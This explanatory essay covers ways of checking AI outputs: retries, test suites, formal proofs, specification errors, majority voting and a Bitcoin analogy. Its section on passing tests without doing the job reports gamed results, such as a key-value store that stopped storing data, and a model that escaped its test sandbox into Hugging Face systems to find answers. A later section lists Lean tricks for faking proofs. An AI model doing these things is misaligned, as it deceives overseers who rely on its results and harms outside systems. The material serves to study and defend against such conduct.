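
As before, let p be the chance that an answer is correct, a the chance that a correct answer passes, and b the chance that a wrong answer passes. Each try passes with probability π = pa + (1 − p)b. The chance that the first accepted answer comes on try k and is correct is (1 − π)^(k−1) × pa. Summing over all k gives pa/π, the same formula as for a single try.

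When tasks include both easy and hard ones, retrying makes accepted answers less reliable on average. Suppose the invoice company's system uses the same check as before and retries each payment until it passes, and each try has the same chance of success as the first.

| Payments per day | One try | Retrying until the check accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 9,702 | 9,968 |
| Wrong and accepted | 20 | 32 |
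| Left for a clerk | 278 | 0 |

Hard invoices are 1% of the total but 23% of those that fail the first time, so a disproportionate share of the retries goes to invoices the system often gets wrong. At $400 per wrong payment, the 12 extra errors cost $4,800 a day. In return, the company saves a clerk about nine hours of work, at two minutes per payment.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan identified this ceiling and measured it on language models of the time. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed the standard ones. Some wrong programs had passed because the standard tests were too narrow. For example, one program meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list wrongly converted decimals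 to whole numbers, but the standard tests for that task contained only whole numbers. Several weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single try by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, even with unlimited retries.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of tries, because models solved the easy tasks quickly and the hard ones remained. This share rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that analysis. When errors were harmful enough, it was best not to try at all.

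Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the tests are more often wrong when a weaker model wrote them, while Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass. Both can be true because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

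Narrow tests remain a problem on larger tasks. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the code changes the benchmark had counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. But if a check never accepts a wrong answer, the only drawback of retrying is the computing time it takes. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of programs that check formal mathematical proofs.

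### Passing the test without doing the job

The calculation above assumes that every try has the same chance of success. A coding agent that reads the error messages after each failure can do better because it can correct its mistakes. But Krentsel and colleagues point out that each message also reveals something about what the test rewards, so the agent may write a program that passes the test without doing what it was meant to do.

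The main example is an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent's version handled about six times as many requests and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the data. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only the pattern's starting number and recalculated each value when it was requested.

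Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to two gaps and recommend fixing both. The requirements omitted that the database had to store whatever values its users supplied, which few people would think to write down. The test conditions also differed from real use, in which values don't follow a pattern. Fixing the second gap resembles Freivalds' coin flips, because if the tester picks random values that the program can't predict, the program has to store them to return them. But a benchmark with random values still wouldn't test other unstated requirements, such as keeping the data after a crash.

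Sometimes realistic test data wouldn't help. In another case that Krentsel and colleagues describe, an optimiser had to balance the load among the specialised parts of an AI model, known as experts. It improved its score by sending no work to some experts, because nobody had specified that all of them had to be used.

Withholding part of the test can discourage such shortcuts. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search program. The result was heavily tailored to the benchmark the agent could see. After Luu warned the agent that a second, hidden benchmark existed, the agent made its improvements more general, and performance on the hidden benchmark became acceptable.

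If answers are hidden from a model, the model must also be unable to access them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Krentsel and colleagues, it was looking for the benchmark's reference solutions.

How often agents cheat depends on the setting. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) responds to a Harvard preprint reporting that 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. Mawer concludes that the danger comes from a team's rules for accepting work, not from bad examples in its code. The experiment covered only one agent and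 one planted cheat.

The invoice company could create the same problem by instructing an agent to get as many invoices as possible through the sum check. If one line of an invoice is illegible, the agent can fill in whatever amount makes the lines add up to the total. Comparing the invoice with the purchase order would expose an invented amount, as long as the agent can't edit the order.

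## Proving that an output meets a specification

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, while tests only show how the program behaves on the inputs someone tried. The proof is written in a language so precise that another program can check each step. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so people can rely on proofs that pass it, even from an AI model that often makes mistakes.

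### How a checker accepts or rejects a proof

Suppose the invoice company pays some suppliers in three instalments and asks a model to write the program that splits the total. The specification requires that the instalments, in whole cents, add up to the total and that no two differ by more than one cent.

The model's first program divides the total by three and rounds down. It works on test invoices of $99, $150 and $300, but it splits $100 into three instalments of $33.33, which leaves a cent unpaid. To prove this program correct, the model would have to show that the three instalments always add up to the total. They don't for $100, so no valid proof exists, and the checker will reject any proof the model submits.

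The model tries again. If the total is n cents, the new program pays n/3, (n + 1)/3 and (n + 2)/3, each rounded down. Every whole number is a multiple of three, or one more, or two more, so the proof needs only three cases:

| Total | First instalment | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3k | k | k | k | 3k |
| 3k + 1 | k | k | k + 1 | 3k + 1 |
| 3k + 2 | k | k + 1 | k + 1 | 3k + 2 |

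In Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant (a system for writing and checking proofs), the first requirement and its proof fit on one line:

```
theorem adds_up (n : Nat) : n / 3 + (n + 1) / 3 + (n + 2) / 3 = n := by omega
```

The part before ":=" is the statement, which covers every natural number n. The word "omega" calls a program that searches for a proof. Lean passes the result to its kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from a fixed set of rules. The kernel rejects an invalid proof, whether it comes from a bug in omega or from a language model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models, because a hallucinated proof only means that the model has to try again. In the earlier formula for checks, b is zero because no output that violates the specification can pass.

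Rocq, another proof assistant, also has a kernel. Dafny and Verus rely on an automated solver instead. The programmer writes the requirements next to the code, the tool turns both into logical formulas, and the solver searches for an input that breaks a requirement. The tool accepts the program only if the solver shows that no such input exists, so it can reject a correct program when the solver runs out of time. Users write less of the proof themselves, but they have to trust the solver, which is much larger than a kernel.

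All this depends on the specification. If the company had left out its second requirement, a program that put the total in the first instalment and nothing in the others would also have a valid proof.

Until recently, few developers could afford to prove their software correct, and for most software a proof would have cost more than the bugs. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. Proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code.

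### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Open-source libraries are shared components that many programs use. Their developers often write fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests continuously. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem turned fuzz tests into theorems. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the method:

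1. A compiler combines a library and one of its fuzz tests into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds instructions that make the program crash on any invalid memory access, which might otherwise go unnoticed.
2. Software generates the theorem to prove: for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
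4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

Claude could have cheated in the last step by rewriting a library so that it did nothing and therefore never crashed. Anthropic and Theorem discouraged this by penalising patches and giving extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. They also logged and audited every patch.

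EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks to produce proofs for 239 fuzz tests. The proofs are long, but nobody has to read them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction.

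Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzz tests are unlikely to generate. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data.

Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

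The guarantee has several limits. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, has a fixed memory budget and runs on a model of Linux and RISC-V, though most people run these libraries on other processors. The proofs don't cover hardware faults. Where Claude had to patch a library, the proof applies only to the patched version. Lim and colleagues also list the computing cost of generating the proofs among the obstacles to routine use.

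Lim and colleagues consider the choice of specification a more serious problem, because a fuzz test usually exercises a library in only one way. They give the example of a small library that reads data in chunks. Suppose a program requests 40 bytes of a 64-byte file, and then 40 more. Only 24 bytes remain, but the library compares the second request with the size of the whole file, so it accepts it and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. The fuzz test reads each file only once and never triggers the bug, so the proof that the test never crashes is valid even though the library is unsafe.

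In 29 of the libraries, the fuzz tests mention on average only 22.1% of the functions that other programs can call. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write replacement tests that can call functions in any permitted order, and these cover 89.3%. The new tests have already revealed new bugs, but proving that they never crash is harder, because the proof must describe every state that earlier calls could leave the library in. The researchers have published the tests as a challenge for others.

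### Signal and x86

Google DeepMind chose properties that matter more directly to users. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues verified code from libsignal, the library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. People guided one AI agent in writing the specification, and a team of other agents wrote the proofs. The proofs cover properties including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the work covered a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal.

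The security company Zellic and its partner V12 worked on formally verifying compiled programs for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) uses a text-comparison routine to show why this is harder than for RISC-V. A simple RISC-V version has 14 instructions, while the optimised x86 version has 316. The proof assumes a particular processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its own code begins.

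| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | ARM (64-bit) | x86 (64-bit) |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean | Lean |
| Software | 239 fuzz tests for 123 libraries | Test program for one-to-one Signal messages | A program together with its standard C library |
| Main result | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication | Every run that gets past start-up ends in a specified way |

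All three projects prove properties of the compiled program. A proof about the source code may not hold for the program that runs, because the compiler may have bugs. Verifying the compiled program removes the compiler from the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold.

### What people still have to trust

The trusted base is far smaller than the proofs. DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project with a similar ratio, in which AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system. The project has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, but the meaning of its main theorem depends on only 6,660 of them, plus some outside components such as a model of the processor.

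Errors in this small part can still cause failures. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib. The post's conclusion, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), describes two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

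Bugs also appear in code next to the verified part. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified software. Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that in its experience bugs repeatedly turn up in unverified parts, such as the code that connects a library to other programs, while large verified parts have remained free of them. Knowing this helps developers find bugs, but anyone who uses the whole library is still exposed to those in its unverified parts.

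The proof checker could have a bug too, but its kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, and users can run a second, independently written kernel on the same proof. An error in the specification is harder to catch, because every kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Proving the wrong statement

People usually describe what they want in ordinary language, which must then be translated into logic. If a model does the translation, it may change the meaning. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), published by the verification company Runtime Verification, gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. The benchmark's developers gave a translation model a deliberately wrong claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct result is 45, since adding two to the exponent multiplies the value by nine. The model translated the claim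 into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

FaithformBench found such silent changes in every specialised translation model it tested, most often in those best at translating correct statements. In another 2026 study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of the well-formed ones were unfaithful. In a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

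An AI model asked to translate existing software into a formal description can also describe the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data in agreement across several computers. Claude returned essentially the one in the appendix of a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses to do this. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the real software.

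To translate existing code into a formal model, Tolmach and Klaus recommend a conventional program with fixed rules rather than a language model. Such a program can also have bugs, but fixing one rule corrects every translation that uses it. Developers can also test the formal model against the original program, as they would when replacing an old program with a new one.

### Guarding against manipulated proofs

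A model rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to change the statement instead of proving it. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny demonstrates some of the tricks with seven tiny Lean files. Lean compiles all seven without an error, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is prime. Three files redefine something in the statement, so that it is true but no longer means what it appears to mean. Two add an unproved assumption or leave a placeholder where the proof should be. One prevents Lean's kernel from checking the proof.

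Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, guards against these tricks. Someone first writes a file with the definitions and the statement to prove, but without a proof. The model submits its own file, which contains the same statement and a proof. Comparator then:

1. compiles the model's file in an isolated environment, so that code inside it can't tamper with the check;
2. compares the statement, and every definition it depends on, with the original;
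3. confirms that the proof uses only assumptions from an approved list;
4. runs the complete proof through the kernel again.

If the model has redefined addition, the second step exposes the change. The third catches hidden assumptions and placeholders, and the fourth catches proofs that the kernel did not check. But if the original file contains the wrong statement, Comparator will accept a proof of it. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs.

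### Do cheap proofs change what software can guarantee?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that once proofs cost less than the bugs they prevent, developers can afford them for ordinary software. He accepts that the difficulty will move to writing the specification, but considers this progress because it is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. Developers might eventually stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces.

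Lorica reports that Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes proofs as guardrails that let AI agents attempt changes engineers would hesitate to make. In the lean-zip project, agents repeatedly rewrote a compression program to make it faster. After each change, Lean rechecked that decompressing a file returned exactly the original, so nobody had to review the change for lost data. The program eventually compressed a 212 MB test collection in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version, although other libraries were faster than both.

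Just writing a specification can also reveal errors. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from the blockchain company Category Labs, describes a bug that the company's engineers found while trying to prove a property of a new design, before anyone had written the program.

Keles objects to the label "formally verified software". Anyone can confirm a bug report, because it only concerns a program's failure on a certain input. A proof covers every input, and one mistake in the trusted base can invalidate it. Engineers trusted earlier verified systems such as seL4 because other experts had reviewed and built on them, and even these systems had bugs. Keles estimates that AI has multiplied the volume of supposedly verified software by perhaps a thousand, far more than experts can review.

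This objection goes back to at least the 1970s, when the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people trust mathematical proofs because other mathematicians read, discuss and reuse them. They thought nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs about programs. Gavran (2026) revisits the debate in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*. Proof checkers have largely solved this problem, since a kernel can check 180 million lines, but people still have to read the specifications.

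Tolmach and Klaus add that choosing a specification involves decisions no prover can make. For a queue that several programs share, someone has to decide whether the order of items matters and what happens when memory runs out. Keles points out that some software, such as a user interface, has no mathematical definition of correctness.

The two sides agree on much. Among the critics, Keles is very optimistic about formal verification, and Tolmach and Klaus welcome its use for finding bugs. The evidence supports Kleppmann and de Moura where a short, stable specification covers what users need. For example, the requirement for lean-zip fits in one sentence, and people can review it once and rely on it through thousands of changes to the program. The evidence supports the critics where the specification is a by-product of something else, as with the fuzz tests, or where a model writes it and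 nobody reads it.

### Checking a chatbot's answers against a policy

A chatbot's answers are a harder case, because each one needs a new translation into logic. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that does this. A customer uploads a document, such as a refund policy, and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules that the customer can review and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into the same variables, and a solver checks the answer against the rules.

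Suppose the invoice company lets suppliers it has worked with for at least two years ask for payment within ten days on invoices under $5,000. The rule has two conditions, years ≥ 2 and amount < 5,000. A supplier writes that it has worked with the company for three years, and the chatbot replies that it can ask for early payment. The solver searches for a case that fits everything the supplier wrote but makes the reply wrong, and finds an invoice for $6,000. The service can then report that the reply is correct only under a further condition, and the chatbot can add the $5,000 limit. If the supplier had written one year instead of three, the solver would have found that the reply contradicted the policy.

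Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99% for these checks. This is an average guarantee, and "up to" makes it a best case. The figure doesn't measure whether the policy is current or whether the supplier has worked with the company for three years. The service also ignores parts of an answer that its variables don't cover, so an accepted answer may still contain errors in those parts.

The solver's reasoning is exact, so wrong verdicts come mainly from translating the text into logic. The company's policy doesn't specify whether the two years begin with the first order or with the signing of a contract. A supplier might have placed its first order three years ago but signed a contract only last year. The solver's verdict on the reply then depends on which reading the translation uses. Reviewing the rules in advance can settle this question, but nobody reviews the translation of each new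 conversation. Amazon's service has several models translate the same text and reports an ambiguity if their translations differ too much. If they all mistranslate the text in the same way, the solver works from the wrong facts.

Companies can avoid this second translation when the output is already structured data. A payment order has separate fields for the supplier, amount and account, so a program can apply rules to them directly, such as requiring a match with the purchase order.

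## Repeating the task until one answer leads, and the comparison with Bitcoin confirmations

When nobody can compute or prove the right answer, a company can have the model do the task several times and compare the results. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how repetition can make a reliable machine from unreliable parts, by running several copies of each part and taking a majority vote. The parts that count the votes can fail too, so the method works only if each part fails rarely enough. This is less of a problem with language models, because an ordinary program can count the matching answers.

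The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the first theorem about the accuracy of majority votes, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns groups that choose between two options, such as guilty and innocent. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If a model reads an invoice correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three runs is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and the majority of five runs about 0.008%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

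A model can misread an invoice in many ways, so the correct reading can win with less than half the votes if it is more likely than any single wrong reading. Voting therefore depends on two assumptions: the runs are independent, and the correct answer is the most likely one.

### Stopping when one answer leads by k votes

Suppose a model reads the total on an invoice as either $748, which is correct, or $784, and has probability p of being correct on each run. The company's program keeps running the model until one reading is k votes ahead. The vote margin is the number of votes by which the leading answer is ahead of the next one.

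Take k = 3 and a sequence of five votes that the correct reading wins 4 to 1. The probability of this sequence is p^4 × (1 − p). Now swap the two readings in every vote. The wrong reading wins the new sequence 4 to 1, and its probability is p × (1 − p)^4. The original sequence is therefore (p/(1 − p))^3 times as likely as the swapped one. Every other sequence gives the same ratio, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. For a lead of k, the odds that the correct reading wins are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, so it wins with probability

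1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.98, the formula gives these results for the company's 2.5 million invoices a year:

| Lead required | Chance that the wrong answer wins | Average number of runs | Wrong payments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 100 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 4.2 in 10,000 | 2.1 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 8.5 in a million | 3.1 | 21 |
| 4 | 1.7 in ten million | 4.2 | 0.4 |

A lead of 3 would meet the company's target of one wrong payment in 10,000. Stopping as soon as one answer has three votes takes almost as many runs (3.06 on average, compared with 3.13) but produces nine times as many errors, because it accepts results of 3 to 2. The lead rule is a case of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. This test needs the fewest runs on average for a given error rate.

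According to the formula, a result of 3 to 0 is no more trustworthy than one of 10 to 7, but this is true only if p is known. A model that reads an invoice correctly 98% of the time would almost never produce a result of 10 to 7, so a close vote suggests that p is much lower for this invoice.

### When the wrong answer is the most likely one

In the earlier example, the 98% is an average over 9,900 ordinary invoices a day, which the system reads correctly almost 99% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it reads correctly only 30% of the time. If it always misreads a hard invoice in the same way, the wrong reading gets 70% of the votes. With a lead of 3, the correct reading then wins only 7% of the time, so voting reduces the number of hard invoices paid correctly from 30 a day to 7.

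Voting removes nearly all the errors on ordinary invoices, but the hard ones alone produce about 93 wrong payments a day, or 23,000 a year instead of the 21 in the table. Requiring a larger lead doesn't help, because the daily number rises from about 86 with a lead of 2 to 93 with a lead of 3, and approaches 100 as the lead grows.

The correct reading wins much more often if the misreadings differ. Suppose a faded scan has seven wrong readings, each with a probability of 10%, while the correct one still has 30%. By the same swapping argument, each wrong reading is at most (1/3)^3, or 1/27, as likely to win as the correct one. The correct reading therefore wins at least 27/34 of the time, or about 79%.

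In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence, the two premises of most such theorems, are in tension. In the invoice example, separate runs on one invoice are independent, but the model may be wrong more often than right on that invoice. Over all invoices, the model is right 98% of the time, but the votes are not independent. After one wrong vote, the invoice is more likely to be a hard one, so the next vote is more likely to be wrong too. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that many jury theorems rely on premises that nobody has justified to predict that huge groups are infallible.

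### Why long tasks need only a slightly larger lead

Voting is most attractive for tasks with many steps, where even rare errors add up. If the model is right 98% of the time at every step, each extra vote of lead makes an error at that step about 49 times rarer. A task with 49 times as many steps therefore needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, to complete s steps without an error with probability t, the lead must be at least about

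ln(s/(1 − t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

For a 95% chance of getting every step right, the required lead is 3 for a thousand steps, 5 for a million and 7 for a billion. The number of runs per step grows just as slowly.

This works only if the program takes a vote after each step. Even at 99% accuracy per step, most hundred-step answers contain an error. The errors fall in different places, so few answers match, and a vote on complete answers takes many more runs to produce a winner. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* calculates that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes.

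### A million steps of the Towers of Hanoi

That paper, which Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab published in November 2025, also tested the idea. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. Language models that tried to write out the whole solution had managed five or six disks before their success rate dropped to zero.

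The system, called MAKER, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. For each move, MAKER worked as follows:

1. It gave the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history.
2. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position.
3. MAKER discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
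4. It repeated the request until one reply was three votes ahead, then used the winning position for the next step.

The researchers had estimated the error rate beforehand and calculated that a lead of 3 would give at least a 95% chance of finishing without a mistake. Replies of normal length were wrong on the order of once in a thousand. At exactly that rate, and with independent errors, a single try per step would have practically no chance of completing a million steps correctly. A lead of 2 would succeed about 35% of the time, and a lead of 3 about 99.9%.

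MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only three votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially with each further round. The expected cost depends on a model's price and accuracy, and the researchers estimated that more expensive reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more for the same result.

Discarding odd replies mattered mainly because they tended to be wrong on the same steps. Once a reply passed about 700 tokens, the model was often repeating itself, and its error rate rose to about 10%. Without the strict rules on length and format, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if their errors were independent.

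Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies, the model had misread the list of disks on one peg, taking the bottom disk for the top one. In two groups of these replies, the model made the same illegal move but wrote down different positions afterwards. MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes. The correct answer won, and later runs increased its lead.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER in a general theory in which small steps and cross-checks keep errors near zero over long chains of work. MAKER matches the theory only in structure, because the theory covers checks with definite verdicts, while MAKER's votes are probabilistic.

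### How far the result extends

A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, but Meyerson and colleagues say they used the puzzle because its known answers make it a convenient test of whether language models can carry out very long tasks. They respond to the objection that real work can usually survive a few mistakes by saying that some safety-critical work can't, and that requiring zero errors exposes problems researchers might otherwise overlook.

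Other objections concern how much help the model received. The prompt gave the model the strategy instead of leaving it to find one. The puzzle also comes divided into steps, and two correct replies match exactly, so a simple program can count the votes. The researchers accept that they tested only execution. They describe a preliminary system in which language models also divide up the task and vote on how to do so. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. For answers that can be worded in different ways, they suggest having a model decide which ones mean the same thing, but that model could also make mistakes, such as treating two different account numbers as equivalent.

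Voting's main limitation is that the correct answer must be the most likely one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They again put the strategy in the prompt, gave the model one step at a time and required a lead of 3. The table shows how often the model o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

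| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One try per step | Lead of 3 | Lead of 3 with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step of the puzzles with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping it was close to zero on most steps, but it was above 50% on a few steps in the larger puzzles, which was enough to ruin nearly every run. The model usually chose the right move but left out a piece when it wrote out a long row of identical ones. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the pieces would help, since the disks in the Towers of Hanoi are numbered. They didn't add MAKER's rules for discarding replies, but they doubt that such rules would catch an error that the model makes consistently.

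Their remedy, lookahead, starts when the first votes on a step disagree. The model then predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and the program takes a vote among the next moves these predictions imply. Predictions that start one move earlier often get a hard step right. With 13 pieces of each colour, lookahead used almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. Different models also had trouble with largely different steps, so combining models might help too.

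The invoice company doesn't know in advance which steps are hard. Before relying on votes, it would have to run the model many times on invoices whose correct readings it already knows, and check the results for each invoice separately.

### Repetition with a judge, and the "Six Sigma Agent"

Even if the correct answer is not the most common one, at least one run may have produced it. If a model reads a faded scan correctly 30% of the time, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of including at least one correct reading. The company then has to identify the correct reading. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) uses a second model, the judge, to give a verdict on each answer. If the judge accepts an answer, the method collects several more verdicts on it and takes the majority.

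Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict a quarter of the time, and the company takes 17 further verdicts on each answer it accepts. If all the verdicts are independent, an accepted reading of the faded scan is correct about 99% of the time. The mathematics is sound, but the paper's experiments don't test whether real judges err independently, because the judge in them was a program that reversed the true verdict at random 25% of the time. The method also needs a judge that accepts fewer than half of the wrong answers, and the models Iyengar analysed narrowly missed that condition on average.

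*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the AI company Lyzr that runs each small task five times on several models and groups answers with similar meanings. If the vote is close, the system adds up to eight more runs. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million tasks, the target of the manufacturing quality-control method Six Sigma, compared with 50,000 for a single run. The appendix explains that the 3.4 figure comes from a formula, not a count of actual errors. By the statistical rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 880,000 tasks without an error.

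The formula gives the probability that most of 13 independent runs are wrong if each has a 5% chance of being wrong. That probability is actually about one in a million. But the system usually stops after five runs, and the probability that at least four of those five are wrong is 30 in a million. If the wrong answers agree, the system accepts them without adding runs.

Correlated errors are a bigger problem. When runs tend to fail together, the paper's upper bound on the error rate is roughly their correlation times 5%. It reports a correlation of 0.08 for models from different families, which gives a bound of about 4,000 errors per million. The paper concludes that its system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but its own bound stays below 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation is less than about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues do acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that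 all the models share. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls agreement on a shared error "confabulation consensus" and attributes it to shared training, similar prompts and the agents' influence on one another.

### How a Bitcoin payment becomes hard to reverse

People who accept payments in Bitcoin, a digital currency without a central bank, also wait for a lead. Computers called miners collect payments into blocks and link each block to the one before it, forming a chain. To add a block, a miner must solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the network adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. If two versions of the chain exist, everyone follows the longer one.

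This makes fraud possible. A customer pays a merchant and secretly starts building another version of the chain, in which the same money goes back to the customer. The merchant sees the payment in the public chain and hands over the goods. If the secret chain becomes longer than the public one, the customer publishes it, and the payment to the merchant disappears. To guard against this, merchants wait until the payment has reached a certain confirmation depth, the number of blocks counted from the one that holds the payment.

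Suppose the attacker has a share q of the network's computing power and honest miners have the rest, p. Each new block then comes from the attacker with probability q. Let r be the probability that the attacker ever gains one block on the honest chain. The attacker either finds the next block, or falls one block further behind and has to gain two. Therefore

r = q + p × r^2,

and if q is less than p, the solution is r = q/p. To catch up from z blocks behind, the attacker has to gain one block z times, which happens with probability (q/p)^z. Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem, because it also describes a gambler who tries to win back a debt in a game with unfavourable odds. The lead rule for votes follows the same pattern. An attacker with 2% of the computing power who is three blocks behind catches up 8.5 times in a million, which is also how often a wrong answer with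 a 2% probability wins by three votes.

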